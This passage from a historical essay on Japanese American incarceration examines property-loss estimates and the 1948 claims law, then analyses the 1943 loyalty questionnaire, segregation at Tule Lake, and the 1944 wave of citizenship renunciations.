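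Interest belongs in the calculation if families would have saved or invested the money, but the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. The bond figures imply a return of about 5.7% a year when inflation averaged about 4.6%, so bondholders earned only about one percentage point a year after inflation. The highest version assumes that families would have earned nearly three times that real return. Some might have managed that by keeping land in California, but it is a generous assumption for a household that would have spent most of its wages.

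The commission's recommendations, in the second part of *Personal Justice Denied*, gave only the 1945 figures and the inflation-adjusted range of $810 million to $2 billion. Other accounts were less careful. In August 1984, the National Coalition for Redress/Reparations told a Senate subcommittee, in testimony archived by Densho, that the commission had put the losses above $6.2 billion in "1983 inflation-adjusted money". That figure was the top of ICF's highest range, and about two-thirds of it was interest. The same testimony credited Broom and Riemer with a total of $350 million in 1941–42 prices. The Los Angeles Times' *Redress Is a Small Price for Monstrosity of Internment* quoted the 1945 ranges without stating which year's dollars they were in. Readers could therefore find totals from $149 million to $6.2 billion that all came from a single study.

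The study also influenced the later payments to survivors. The commission's chair, Joan Bernstein, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Japanese Internment Camp Report* that the proposed $20,000 per person was based "in large part" on the study.

### What people could claim

The Japanese American Evacuation Claims Act, which President Truman signed in July 1948, gave people 18 months to file claims. They could claim for uninsured damage to or loss of land, buildings and belongings if it was "a reasonable and natural consequence of the evacuation or exclusion". The US Code's *Section 1981* (2012), which reproduces the main provision as later amended, also covers losses by people who had left the coast just before the Army ordered them out, and goods lost in government storage.

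Congress excluded claims for lost wages and profits, time in confinement, mental suffering, injury or death in the camps, and the cost of starting again elsewhere. The commission found that Congress had considered such losses too speculative. That description fits grief or stigma better than wages, since a clerk's lost salary is often easier to estimate than the value of a half-grown crop. Broom and Riemer's figures suggest that most adults lost more in income than in property.

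An earlier, broader bill would have created a commission under the secretary of the interior, with wide discretion to decide what was fair in each case. It would also have covered any "other impairment of assets" that fairly arose from the removal. A House committee struck out those words, and its subcommittee chairman said he expected the rewritten bill to cost much less.

Mary Sogawa's case shows how much that deletion mattered. She was born in Colorado and worked as a domestic servant in Los Angeles until the government interned her employer as an enemy alien. Just before her removal in May 1942, she spent $109.50 on suitcases, a trunk and bedding for camp. She left the Rohwer camp in Arkansas for a job in St Louis in 1943, and in 1947 she paid $115 to return to Los Angeles with her luggage. She claimed a total of $615, including lost earnings.

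In *Claim of Mary Sogawa* (1950), the Justice Department rejected Sogawa's claim for lost earnings, which the law expressly excluded. Her claim for luggage, bedding and train fare was harder to decide. The Japanese American Citizens League compared these expenses to the price of crutches, which someone who breaks a leg in a car accident can recover even though the crutches are worth what they cost. The department answered that Sogawa had exchanged money for things of equal value, which was not literally a "loss". It also reasoned that Congress had known about such expenses and had removed the phrase that might have covered them.

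This is a defensible reading of the statute, but it produced an odd result. Sogawa could have claimed for her trunk if thieves had stolen it from a warehouse. She had less claim to the price she paid for it, even though she bought it only because of the removal.

### The burden of proof

Claimants had to prove what they had lost and that the removal had caused the loss. The Justice Department aimed to reach the same result as a trial. When a claimant could not supply information, the department's policy was that "the amount should be on the low side". Missing records, including tax returns that the government itself had destroyed, therefore reduced what families received.

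Officials examined even tiny claims closely. One person claimed $7.50 for Japanese phonograph records they had destroyed because of a rumour that the authorities would arrest anyone who owned them. The Justice Department refused because it attributed the loss to wartime hysteria rather than the removal. It allowed $3 for the cost of advertising a car for sale, after a thorough review. Until 1956, claimants who disagreed with the attorney general's decision could not appeal to a court.

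### The 1951 settlement offer

People filed 26,568 claims for a total of $148 million, an average of about $5,570. At first the attorney general had to decide each claim formally, and he decided only 232 in 1949 and 1950, a pace at which deciding them all would have taken more than two centuries.

Congress sped up the claims process in 1951 by letting the Justice Department settle claims without a formal decision, for no more than $2,500 or 75% of the claim's value, whichever was less. The $2,500 ceiling therefore applied only to claims above about $3,333.

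| Value of the claim | 75% of it | Most the department could offer | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $750 | $750 | 75% |
| $3,000 | $2,250 | $2,250 | 75% |
| $6,000 | $4,500 | $2,500 | 42% |
| $20,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 | 12.5% |

Suppose a family lost $6,000 worth of property in 1942 and could prove all of it. Three-quarters of the claim is $4,500, but quick settlements were capped at $2,500. The department valued losses at 1942 prices and paid no interest. Consumer prices rose by about 60% between 1942 and 1952, so $2,500 in 1952 bought only what about $1,560 had bought in 1942. In real terms, the settlement repaid about a quarter of the loss.

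The family could instead refuse and wait for a formal decision, with no idea how long it would take. Many claimants had left the camps with little money and were trying to start again, and some died while they waited. Most people settled, and the department had resolved about 22,000 claims this way by the end of 1955.

The ceiling hurt owners of farms and businesses most. In 1956, about 2,000 large claims remained, worth some $55 million, more than a third of the total claimed. Congress then raised the limit on settlements to $100,000 and allowed claimants to take disputes to the Court of Claims, though only 15 cases went there. It also opened the programme to people whom the Justice Department had interned as enemy aliens and later released, if they had filed on time. This corrected an unfair gap, since the FBI had arrested many Issei business owners before the Army removed anyone. The government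 paid the last settlement in 1965.

### How much did the law repay?

The share of property losses that the 1948 law repaid depends on which loss estimate is used. ICF had already subtracted the $37 million paid under the law from its property figures, so the table adds it back.

| Estimate of property lost | Amount | Share covered by $37 million |
|---|---|---|
| Broom and Riemer's median, applied to all adults | $77 million | 48% |
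| ICF's low estimate | $78 million | 47% |
| Total of all claims filed | $148 million | 25% |
| ICF's high estimate | $243 million | 15% |
| The unsourced estimate | $400 million | 9% |

The shares in the table are somewhat too high. Most of the payments came in the 1950s, and consumer prices rose by about half between 1945 and 1955, so $37 million was worth about $25 million in 1945 dollars. That is between about a tenth and two-fifths of the property losses in ICF's range. The lower end is close to the popular claim that the law repaid less than ten cents on the dollar, but the evidence does not establish that the share was so small.

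The true share is more likely in the lower half of that range than at the top. Broom and Riemer's figure understates the total loss if a few families lost a great deal, and people without documents claimed too little or nothing at all. But ICF's high estimate exceeds the $200 million that families were said to have left behind in 1942, so it can be right only if they also lost heavily on property they sold before leaving.

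### Did incarceration help some careers?

Broom and Riemer found that removal had pushed many people into less stable and less prestigious work soon after the war. Some former farmers and shopkeepers became contract gardeners. But the economist Jaime Arellano-Bover (2021), in *Displacement, Diversity, and Mobility*, found that incarceration raised earnings on average in the longer run. According to a summary by ICPSR, a social science data archive, men who had been in the camps earned 9 to 22% more than they would have otherwise, measured 5 to 15 years after they left.

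The census did not record who had been in a camp, so Arellano-Bover combined camp records with a survey of Japanese American families to predict how likely each man was to have been confined, based on his census details. He then compared the change in these men's earnings with the change among Japanese and Chinese Americans who had not been confined. This difference-in-differences method removes any fixed gap in earnings between the two groups, but it gives the right answer only if their earnings would have moved in parallel without the incarceration.

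He attributes the gain mainly to mobility. Men who had lost their jobs and property had to choose new occupations and places to live, and the camps brought together people from many lines of work who could tell one another about opportunities. He found no sign that the men worked more or that their cultural preferences had changed. If he is right, many men had been stuck before the war in jobs that paid less than they could have earned elsewhere, perhaps because of prejudice, family ties and a lack of information.

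Other comparisons are less encouraging. Japanese American men from the West Coast earned less 25 years after the war than they otherwise would have, judging by a comparison with Japanese Americans in Hawaii, who mostly stayed in their homes. That comparison is imperfect because Hawaii's economy changed a great deal in those years. Chinese Americans on the mainland are also an imperfect comparison group, because their prospects improved after the United States and China became allies. People sent to camps in poorer areas found it harder to get ahead, many of them missed out on higher education, and their children also did worse.

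Even if the average gain was real, it does not cancel the property losses. A man could earn a better salary in the 1950s and still have lost a house, a lease and three years of pay. The people who gained were often not those who had lost most. Many Issei were in their fifties and sixties when they left the camps and had few working years left to benefit from a new career. Suppose that a 30-year-old Nisei who would otherwise have earned $3,000 a year earned 15% more. The extra $450 a year could make up a loss of $3,500 in about eight years, ignoring inflation and interest. His 62-year-old father, who had spent thirty years building up the farm, would not have enough working years left to do the same.

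## What did the loyalty questionnaire measure?

In February 1943, less than a year after most families had lost their homes, farms and jobs, the government asked every adult in the ten camps to declare loyalty to the United States. About 87% gave the answer officials wanted, but only about 75% of Nisei men did.

The loyalty questionnaire is the only record of what nearly all the confined Japanese American adults were willing to say about the United States, so it is a natural place to look for an effect of the land laws. But it was a security check, not an opinion survey. People answered it in confinement, without knowing what a yes or a no would lead to, and Nisei men had to answer the two most important questions in front of an Army recruiter.

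### Why the Army and the WRA wanted answers

The government meant the questionnaire to get people out of the camps. By the autumn of 1942, according to *Personal Justice Denied*, Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy had come to believe the government could not hold people in "pens" forever. He also wanted Nisei to be allowed to join the Army, which had stopped accepting nearly all of them earlier that year. A War Department study in September advised against using them "because of the universal distrust in which they are held". McCloy persuaded his superiors otherwise, and on January 1, 1943, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, approved an all-Nisei combat team.

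A War Department committee then took a week to work out how the government could release Nisei from the camps. It proposed a questionnaire that would reveal "tendencies of loyalty or disloyalty", with the FBI and naval intelligence checking each name against their files. The WRA had no part in this planning, but when it heard of the scheme, it asked for everyone aged 17 or over to be included, even the Issei. Anyone who wanted to leave camp for a job already needed a security check, and these checks sometimes took so long that the job was gone before the WRA let the person leave.

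Densho's *Loyalty Registration* lists four purposes for the registration: deciding who could leave camp, who could do defence work, who could show their loyalty by serving in the Army, and whom to segregate as disloyal. An inmate could not tell which of these decisions a particular answer would affect.

General DeWitt, who had carried out the removal, opposed the plan. He had always said that nobody could tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones. If a form and a file check could distinguish them in 1943, the government would have trouble explaining why it had not tried those methods in 1942.

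Preparations for registration were hasty. Ten Army teams trained in Washington for about a week and reached the camps in early February, and registration began at most camps around February 10. *The Loyalty Crisis at Manzanar*, a history of the programme, records that the Army gave its teams a list of likely questions with answers, while the War Relocation Authority (WRA) prepared nothing similar for its part. The WRA later admitted that it had been too absorbed in the mechanics of the operation to consult residents. Its *Report of todate Results of Registration of Japanese Americans in Relocation Center* (1943), an early report from Rohwer, in Arkansas, describes meetings of about 225 people who asked many questions but showed a "very evident attitude of reserve and suspicion".

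### Three versions of Question 28

Nisei men filled in an Army form, the "Statement of United States Citizen of Japanese Ancestry". Everyone else filled in a WRA form called "Application for Leave Clearance". Both forms had about 30 questions, and the last two on the Army form became notorious. *Army Enlistment and Leave Clearance Registration and Question 28* reprints the wordings of Question 28 that the WRA published after the war.

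| Who answered | Question 27 | Question 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Nisei men | Would you serve in combat, wherever ordered? | Will you swear "unqualified allegiance" to the US, defend it against any attack, and forswear allegiance to the Japanese emperor or any other foreign power? |
| Nisei women | Would you volunteer for the Army Nurse Corps or the Women's Army Auxiliary Corps? | The same, without the promise to defend the US |
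| Issei, at first | The same as for Nisei women | The same as for Nisei women |
| Issei, from February 12 | Unchanged | Will you obey US laws and do nothing to interfere with the war effort? |

The original Question 28 asked the Issei to forswear Japan. Since they could not become American citizens, they feared that doing so would make them "men without a country", but if they refused, they risked deportation or separation from their children. The WRA recognized the problem within days and sent the milder wording to every camp on February 12. It never corrected Question 27, so elderly Issei men still had to say whether they would volunteer as Army nurses.

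Prewar exclusion affected the questionnaire most clearly through the bar on citizenship rather than the land laws. If the WRA had kept the original wording, large numbers of Issei might have refused for a purely legal reason, and officials might have counted them as disloyal.

The Nisei had a different objection to Question 28. Forswearing allegiance to the emperor implied that they had once been loyal to him, so some citizens suspected a trick to make them admit it. Question 27 worried them too, because answering yes looked like volunteering. This was an easy conclusion to draw at Manzanar, in California, where the camp's attorney introduced registration to residents' representatives by describing the planned combat unit, according to the National Park Service's *Historic Resource Study/Special History Study*.

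It was not clear whether people had to register. *The Loyalty Crisis at Manzanar* describes the Army form as voluntary and the WRA form as compulsory. Mission US's *Statement of United States Citizen of Japanese Ancestry* (2020), a teaching guide, says the military required it of all draft-age Nisei. The administration at Tule Lake announced that registration was compulsory, but roughly 3,000 people there refused.

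### How many people said no?

The WRA counted 77,957 people eligible to register. *Personal Justice Denied* gives the total number of yes answers, and *The Loyalty Crisis at Manzanar* gives most of the other categories.

| Final reply to Question 28 | People | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified yes | 68,018 | 87.3% |
| No | 5,376 | 6.9% |
| Did not register | 3,254 | 4.2% |
| Qualified answer | 1,041 | 1.3% |
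| Registered but left it blank | 234 | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 34 | Under 0.1% |

The 34 people in the last row are probably those whose replies the WRA could not establish, since its table had a column for "unknown". *The Loyalty Crisis at Manzanar* gives 65,078 yes answers, which is inconsistent with its other figures. That number would leave nearly 3,000 people unaccounted for and would be 83.5% of those eligible, but the paper reports 87.4%.

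Some histories put the number of "no" answers at about 6,700 instead of 5,376, probably because the WRA counted twice. It drew up a chart in September 1943 called *Original responses to question 28 on DSS Form 304A and WRA form*. The table it published in 1946 gives final replies, which include changes people made up to September 1943 and the answers of those who turned 17 in the meantime. If 6,700 is the original count, at least 1,300 people withdrew a "no" within about seven months. The stray figure of 65,078 may also be an original count, of people who first answered yes.

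The difference may also be due to how qualified answers were counted. At Poston, in Arizona, an Army count in April 1943 found 671 Nisei men who had said no, while the WRA's final table has 501. The final table also lists 115 men with qualified answers, a group for which the Army's count had no separate column. If the Army included these men under "no", the true drop was only 55.

Sources also differ on how many Nisei men across all the camps did not give an unqualified yes. *Personal Justice Denied* reports that about 4,600 of some 21,000, or 22%, said no, qualified their answer or did not reply. *The Loyalty Crisis at Manzanar* reports 26.3%, or about 5,500 men. The extra 900 may be men who never registered.

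Densho Encyclopedia's *Questions 27 and 28* gives a much larger estimate of about 20,000 people who used the process to protest, counting both questions. If that is roughly right, about half of the protesters objected only to Question 27, so they were refusing to serve in the Army or the nursing corps, not refusing allegiance.

### Parents, sons and daughters

The Issei, who were barred from owning farmland, refused far less often than their citizen children. If the ban had made people disloyal, the Issei should have refused more often.

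| Group | No unqualified yes, all camps | No unqualified yes, Poston |
|---|---|---|
| Nisei men | 26.3% | 17.7% |
| Nisei women | About 15% | 4.7% |
| Issei men | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Issei women | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Everyone at Poston registered, and only 30 of the 5,896 Issei there did not give a plain yes. This suggests that many of the Issei in the national figure had failed to register, especially at Tule Lake, rather than refused Question 28 itself.

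This counts against the claim that exclusion from land made people disloyal, but less than it seems to from the percentages. The Issei were answering an easier question. A man could want Japan to win the war and still honestly promise to obey American laws and not interfere with the war effort. The Issei also had more to fear from answering "no", because the government could deport them. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of attachment to the United States. They are somewhat better evidence about disloyal acts, since nearly all the Issei promised not to commit them, though a spy would have promised the same.

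Comparing Nisei men with Nisei women avoids some of these problems, because both had the same parents, had lived under the same land laws and had gone through the same removal. At Poston, the men were nearly four times as likely not to give an unqualified yes, and the land laws do not explain that gap. The women's question left out the promise to defend the country, and women were not going to be asked to fight. Much of the refusal among Nisei men was probably about the Army.

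The comparison between generations also does not rule out that the Nisei resented what the land laws had done to their parents. Gurr's theory of relative deprivation allows for this, but it would predict anger about removal at least as strongly, because removal took away rights the Nisei themselves had held.

### Manzanar and Minidoka

Differences between the camps are harder to reconcile with an explanation based on the land laws. The Army's *Statistics on Forms Executed by Male American Citizens (1943)*, dated April 8, lists how many Nisei men had registered at each camp and how many had answered no.

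| Camp | Registered | Said no | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzanar, California | 1,826 | 913 | 50% |
| Tule Lake, California | 2,342 | 836 (estimate) | 36% |
| Central Utah (Topaz) | 2,420 | 806 | 33% |
| Heart Mountain, Wyoming | 1,881 | 451 | 24% |
| Gila River, Arizona | 2,488 | 547 | 22% |
| Colorado River (Poston), Arizona | 3,356 | 671 | 20% |
| Rohwer, Arkansas | 1,585 | 300 (estimate) | 19% |
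| Granada, Colorado | 1,117 | 117 | 10% |
| Jerome, Arkansas | 1,341 | 110 (estimate) | 8% |
| Minidoka, Idaho | 1,607 | 32 | 2% |
| **All camps** | **19,963** | **4,783** | **24%** |

The Tule Lake figure understates the resistance there, because the count leaves out men who refused to register.

Most people at Minidoka came from in or around Seattle and Portland, and Washington and Oregon had alien land laws too. Only 2% of the men at Minidoka refused allegiance, which suggests that living under such a law was not enough to make many Nisei refuse. Differences between the states also cannot explain the whole range of refusal rates. Manzanar, Topaz and Granada all held mainly Californians, who had lived under the same law, but their rates were 50%, 33% and 10%.

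This evidence has a gap. Many families at Minidoka had run shops and hotels in cities, where the land laws affected them less than they affected farmers. But most people at Manzanar came from Los Angeles and its suburbs, and many of them had city jobs too.

*Personal Justice Denied* attributes much of the difference to how the camps were run. Minidoka's director discussed the questionnaire with Issei leaders before holding public meetings. Some of those leaders took part in the meetings, and residents could discuss the questions. At Tule Lake, the staff allowed no discussion from the floor. Gangs formed to stop people from registering, the administration removed a group of resisters, and the community council resigned.

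Good management probably helped, but its effect may be overstated. A director can consult leaders more easily if they already trust him, and residents' attitudes before February 1943 may have shaped how each camp was run. Recent events mattered too. In December 1942, soldiers at Manzanar had fired into a crowd and killed two people. Poston had also had serious unrest that autumn, yet its refusal rate was below average.

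The answers also depended on one another. Frank Kageta recalled that his block at Tule Lake voted not to sign because of rumours, and that people then accused him of going to the office to sign anyway. If a block of a hundred adults votes to refuse, the result looks like a hundred disloyal people but is closer to one decision. Small differences in a camp's mood, or in the skill of a few organizers, could therefore produce very large differences in its number of refusals.

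### Why people refused

Anger at the government was the reason people gave most plainly. One man told the federal commission in the 1980s that he had answered no to both questions "not because of disloyalty" but because of the "disgusting and shabby treatment" he had received. When officers later asked whether he would renounce his citizenship, he said yes as an act of rebellion, but he never returned the form required to do so. Another man wanted to fight back because the government had violated his legal rights and no one outside was helping.

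Family ties influenced answers in different ways. Parents and children filled in separate forms, and many feared that the government would split up families whose answers did not match. In Densho (2010), Frank Isamu Kikuchi describes a father and son in different situations facing the same question, when "your family might be broken up" because of the answer. A 19-year-old eldest son, responsible for his parents and siblings, made up his mind during the long walk to the administration building. He cursed the colonel and refused to serve, then answered yes to the question about allegiance. The War Relocation Authority (1943) sent the Army reports from Minidoka that also show parental pressure. According to these reports, some of the men who volunteered were heads of families and no longer had to answer to their parents.

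Some people refused because they feared having to leave camp. The title "Application for Leave Clearance" suggested that a cooperative answer might lead to eviction, and families who had lost their homes and savings had nowhere to go. A former inmate described the temptation for a man with no livelihood to answer "no" twice and stay in camp with his dependents. "In such cases the issue is survival, not loyalty", he concluded. A family that still owned a house had less reason to fear release than a tenant who had lost his lease, so property loss could have increased refusals without changing how anyone felt about the United States.

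The land laws may have affected answers indirectly, by keeping many farmers as tenants and so leaving them poor after removal. But this would have applied most to the Issei, who hardly ever refused the revised question.

The qualified answers are the most revealing. The WRA quoted two that it considered mild: "Yes, if my civil rights are fully restored" and "Yes, if I can return immediately to my former home". It later counted "yes, if" and "no, unless" together because it considered them equivalent. People who answered this way were offering allegiance on conditions the government could have met, which in Hirschman's terms is voice rather than exit.

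The word "restored" also shows that the Nisei were asking for what they had lost in 1942, when they could already own land. Someone whose main grievance was the alien land laws would have wanted more than a return to life before the war. The answers preserved in the WRA's account therefore suggest that removal was the main grievance, although two examples are too few to represent all 1,041 people who qualified their answers.

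A naval intelligence report from the time supports this reading. It found that Issei opposed their sons' enlistment more because they had lost faith in America than because they disliked the idea of fighting Japan. They pointed out that the government had treated citizens and aliens alike, which suggested to them that it did not regard the Nisei as full citizens. None of the former inmates whom *Personal Justice Denied* quotes on the questionnaire mentions the land laws, but they were speaking some forty years later to a commission investigating removal, so they had little reason to bring up older grievances.

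Some refusals did express support for Japan. *Personal Justice Denied* accepts that some people wanted to go to Japan and serve it, and nearly 3,000 of those who resisted registration asked to be sent there. Densho goes too far in concluding that people's decisions were not expressions of loyalty or disloyalty at all, but measured responses to extreme circumstances. Both supporters of Japan and angry Americans answered the form, which could not distinguish between them.

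The yes answers are just as hard to interpret. Some people said yes out of faith in the country, and others because they wanted to get out of camp. One man explained that "this is the only country I have". One family, who all answered yes, cited a Japanese proverb that adoptive parents are one's real parents.

### Who said no?

At the University of California, the sociologist Dorothy Thomas directed the largest wartime study of the people the government classed as disloyal. Her co-author Richard Nishimoto, an Issei confined at Poston, had a Stanford engineering degree but had run a fruit and vegetable market because no one would hire him as an engineer. Their book, *The Spoilage* (1946), relied on observers living in the camps, many of them inmates.

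Thomas and Nishimoto, whose work Thomas continued in a later volume, found that the likelihood of being classed as disloyal varied considerably with background. It was higher among Buddhists than Christians, among farm families than city families, among Californians than people from the Northwest, and among Nisei who had gone to school in Japan than those who had not.

The result for farm families is what a land-law explanation predicts. But farmers, especially tenants, had also lost heavily in 1942. Farmers were more likely than city people to be Buddhist, and less likely to have white friends or employers outside the camps who could help them resettle. The result is therefore consistent with resentment of the land laws, resentment of removal, and fear of having nowhere to go.

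The regional difference is consistent with Minidoka's low count, but it is similarly hard to interpret because Northwesterners differed from Californians in occupation and religion as well as in where they were confined.

Schooling in Japan is easier to connect with attachment to Japan, since the Kibei had lived there and often had close family in the country. About 9,000 American citizens had received some education in Japan, according to a report by the community analysts, social scientists the War Relocation Authority employed to study the camps. Staff at Manzanar concluded from the registration results that some Kibei had almost nothing in common with other Nisei and were "citizens in name only", though the analysts warned that this described only some of them. Kibei also had particular reasons to expect bad treatment, because officials had singled them out as dangerous since before the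 war.

Thomas and Nishimoto argued that the government had often stigmatized people as disloyal for reasons that had little to do with political allegiance, and that its treatment of them then produced real disaffection. Densho Encyclopedia's *The Spoilage (book)* sets out the main criticisms of their study. Marvin Opler, an anthropologist who worked at Tule Lake, objected that it leaned too heavily on one fieldworker, who relied on about two dozen factional leaders. That objection mostly affects the study's account of what happened after segregation. Yuji Ichioka's criticism matters more for the land laws. He complained that Thomas and Nishimoto wrote in a "historical vacuum", with nothing to link wartime behaviour to the prewar past. Because their study looked for causes only after 1941, it cannot rule out earlier ones.

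### How officials judged the answers

Question 28 was only part of the screening. The forms also asked about schooling, jobs, knowledge of Japanese, relatives in Japan, foreign travel and investments, religion, clubs, sports, hobbies, magazines and dual citizenship. The Japanese American Joint Board, made up almost entirely of military intelligence officers with one member from the WRA, had to use all these answers to make a recommendation about each citizen.

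DeWitt asked whether the board would presume a person loyal if it had no information about them, a question the board never settled. Presuming loyalty would embarrass the government, which had justified removal by claiming that no one could know who was loyal. But if the board presumed disloyalty, it could clear hardly anyone, because most Nisei were too young to have any record.

It first tried to score people's answers with a points system, which failed. Assigning cases to individual members failed too. In the end it used a changing list of warning signs, any one of which could lead to a recommendation against release:

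- being a Kibei
- refusing to register
- leading an organization controlled or dominated by aliens
- holding substantial fixed deposits, a kind of savings account, in Japan.

None of these was a crime, and several were ordinary results of having Japanese parents. The savings test was especially poor evidence, since DeWitt's command counted 29,704 fixed deposit accounts in Japanese banks. The command also indexed Japanese-language newspapers from 1937 to 1942 and marked people as suspicious if they had belonged to certain organizations, including one that had sent money to Japan for its 1904–05 war with Russia. The Army abandoned this project after two and a half years for lack of staff, and there is no indication that it uncovered any espionage or sabotage.

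The board handled nearly 39,000 cases and recommended against release in 12,600 of them, more than twice the 5,376 people of both generations whose final answer was "no". The WRA, which made the final decisions, reportedly released about half of those 12,600 people anyway. No one reported any espionage or sabotage by this group of more than 6,000. If even one in a thousand of them had been likely to commit such an act, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 400. This shows that the board's warning signs were very bad at identifying dangerous people, though it doesn't prove that the rest were harmless, because the WRA presumably released the people it considered safest.

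In an article about one man's experience of the screening, which Legal History Blog summarizes, Eric Muller argues that a security programme built around loyalty was incoherent and that the people who ran it were blind to what they were doing. The board's record supports him. Its members and the WRA disagreed about thousands of the people they both reviewed, partly because they had no shared definition of loyalty. One disloyal act is enough to prove someone disloyal, but proving someone loyal would require examining their whole life and finding no such act, which no one could do for tens of thousands of people.

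From the summer of 1943, the WRA reviewed people who had not given an unqualified yes, as well as people who had asked to go to Japan or had adverse reports in their files. Some had changed their answers by then. Of those who still refused, the WRA sent most to Tule Lake and treated their replies, given under these conditions, as settled facts about them.

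## Why did thousands renounce citizenship or ask to go to Japan?

During the war, about 20,000 people asked the US government to send them to Japan, and more than 5,500 Nisei gave up their American citizenship. But the number who sailed from the camps was only about a quarter of the number who had asked to go, and nearly all the renunciants later asked for their citizenship back. The requests and renunciations look like the best evidence that many Japanese Americans had turned against the United States, because both could have far more serious consequences than answering "no" to Question 28, but what happened later weakens that evidence.

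### How the requests grew

Officials called an Issei's request to go to Japan "repatriation" and a Nisei's "expatriation". Such requests were fairly uncommon in the first months of confinement. In December 1942, General DeWitt drew up a plan to move everyone who had made one to a separate camp, along with several other suspect groups and all their immediate families. According to *Personal Justice Denied*, he expected to move about 5,600 people in total, so the number of requests must have been well below that.

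Ngai records in *The World War II Internment of Japanese Americans* that more than 3,000 people applied to go to Japan during the loyalty registration of early 1943. The running total passed 9,000 that year and reached nearly 20,000 in 1944, about 16% of everyone confined.

The requests from the camps came in surges after registration, segregation and the draft, which is hard to explain if the land laws were the main cause. California had barred the Issei from owning farmland for almost thirty years before the removal, and anyone who wanted to live in Japan could have sailed before the war, as thousands did. The comparison with the prewar years isn't perfect, because by 1943 most families no longer had a farm or shop to give up.

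The War Relocation Authority's *The Significant Factors in Requests for Repatriation and Expatriation* (1944) closely examines one of these surges. At Manzanar, 684 people had requests on file on January 1, 1944, and almost all left for Tule Lake in February. About 377 more had applied by mid-April. The camp's community analyst talked to applicants and to people who had considered applying but decided against it, and read the records of their hearings.

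He thought the draft had set off the new wave. The Army had announced in January that it would conscript Nisei, and parents did not want their sons to die for a country that might deport the family afterwards. They also feared that Japan would treat the relatives of an American soldier as disgraced. Other applicants had heard that Manzanar was about to close, or had waited months for permission to leave and assumed the worst. Kibei had convinced one another that the government would never clear them.

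The analyst's explanation includes anger over property lost in the removal, but he did not mention the land laws. He found that some Issei, after what had happened to them and their belongings, had come to see their years of trying to stay in America as a mistake. For these people, removal may have confirmed an older disappointment. He also found that people who answered yes to Question 28 had much the same grievances as those who answered no, and that something as small as a pleasant recent visit to Japan could decide how a person answered.

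### Who went to Tule Lake

The WRA at first refused to segregate whole categories of people, since the government had already done that once, with many injustices. It gave way in May 1943 under pressure from a Senate committee, the War Department and the JACL. In July it announced that it would send five groups to Tule Lake:

- people who had asked to go to Japan and had not withdrawn the request by July 1
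- people who had answered no to Question 28, or refused to answer, and had not changed their minds
- people to whom the WRA had denied leave because of adverse evidence in their files
- aliens from Justice Department internment camps whom that department wanted held
- relatives who chose to stay with any of these.

Between September 1943 and May 1944, Tule Lake held 18,422 people. About 39% were there because they had asked to go to Japan, 26% because of their answers on the questionnaire, and 31% as family members. About 6,000 had already been living in the camp and stayed, and some of them professed disloyalty just to avoid another move.

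Even people who refused to change a "no" might not have been expressing their own views. The Manzanar analyst, quoted by the National Park Service, was surprised that only 796 of the 2,242 people listed for segregation there had kept to a "no". He thought community pressure was the main reason these 796 held out, although few would admit it.

### Conflict and army rule

The WRA put up a double eight-foot fence at Tule Lake and increased the guard to a battalion, with six tanks parked in plain view. New arrivals found the housing overcrowded and the best jobs taken.

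On October 15, 1943, a truck taking a crew to the camp farm overturned and killed a worker. The farm workers went on strike. The administration fired them, brought in "loyal" inmates from other camps to harvest the crops, and took food from the inmates' warehouses to feed the replacements. On November 1, a large crowd gathered while WRA director Dillon Myer was visiting, and a group of men beat the chief medical officer. On November 4, a fight broke out over the food, and soldiers entered the camp.

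Accounts of that night differ. *Personal Justice Denied* describes a gang that tried to stop food from leaving and fought the camp's security staff. But it also prints the testimony of Tokio Yamane, an inmate who said white staff had been stealing the food. According to him, a residents' committee sent him to calm the crowd, and staff armed with guns and bats seized him and beat him until daybreak. He was then jailed in the stockade, a jail inside the camp. The Army eventually held about 350 men there, some for as long as eight months, and never charged any of them.

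The commission says the Army controlled the camp until January 15, 1944. The trial court findings attached to Denman's (1949) appeal ruling in *Acheson v. Murakami* date martial law from November 13 to January 24. By either end date, the Army ruled the camp for at least two months, with frequent searches of people's rooms.

### The groups that wanted to return to Japan

Some inmates wanted the WRA to separate them from neighbours they considered secretly loyal to the United States. By the spring of 1944 they had organized openly, and their main group took the name Sokuji Kikoku Hoshi Dan, the Organization to Return Immediately to the Homeland to Serve. A branch for young men, the Hokoku Seinen Dan, offered Japanese classes, lectures and morning exercises that grew more military over time. The WRA allowed the activities because it believed the members were preparing for life in Japan.

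Many young Nisei joined the classes because they expected to end up in Japan. But the court's findings also describe gangs that beat critics and a widespread fear of being called an *inu* (dog), or informer. In July 1944, someone cut the throat of Mr Hitomi, the manager of the camp's cooperative store, whom people had accused of informing. The Japanese members of the store's board and the camp's Japanese police then resigned.

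Yamane became athletic director of the Hokoku Seinen Dan and later renounced his citizenship. He recalled that he asked the Spanish embassy for help after the beating, but that it could not protect him because he was an American citizen. "American society rejected me", he told an interviewer decades later, and he saw no choice but to become Japanese.

### The law of July 1, 1944

Until 1944, Americans could not renounce their citizenship on US soil in wartime, so that nobody could do so to avoid the Army or help an enemy. A law passed that year allowed it if the attorney general agreed that it would not harm national defence.

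Attorney General Francis Biddle expected the Supreme Court to rule that the government could not detain citizens without charge. He wanted to free most people in the camps but keep holding the pro-Japan activists, whom he could detain as enemy aliens if they renounced their citizenship. The law allowing renunciation was also a compromise, since some members of Congress wanted to take citizenship from everyone who had answered no on the questionnaire.

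The Army had a similar problem. Barbara Takei's *Legalizing Detention* (Discover Nikkei, 2013) describes the Army's secret list of 4,963 people to keep in detention, 3,066 of them at Tule Lake. But in November 1944, McCloy was still asking what legal authority the government had to hold citizens it had not charged with a crime. Takei concludes that the Army solved the problem by rushing people into renouncing their citizenship.

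The law was certainly meant to make detention legal, but the evidence that the government planned a rush of renunciations is weaker. Biddle expected far fewer than he got, and the WRA's legal office worried that embittered young people would do something they would regret for life. Even so, the office told staff not to discourage anyone. The government could have caused the rush without planning it, and it did very little to stop it.

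### The rush to renounce

| Date | What had happened | Applications to renounce |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 1944 | The Justice Department had published the procedure in October | 17 properly filed |
| Mid-December | The Hokoku Seinen Dan was handing out blank forms | About 600 |
| December 17–19 | The Army lifted the ban on the coast and the WRA said it would close the camps | Not recorded |
| December 26 | News of the closures had spread through Tule Lake | About 2,000 arrived in Washington |
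| Early January 1945 | Hearing officers were on their way back to Tule Lake | Another 3,400 |

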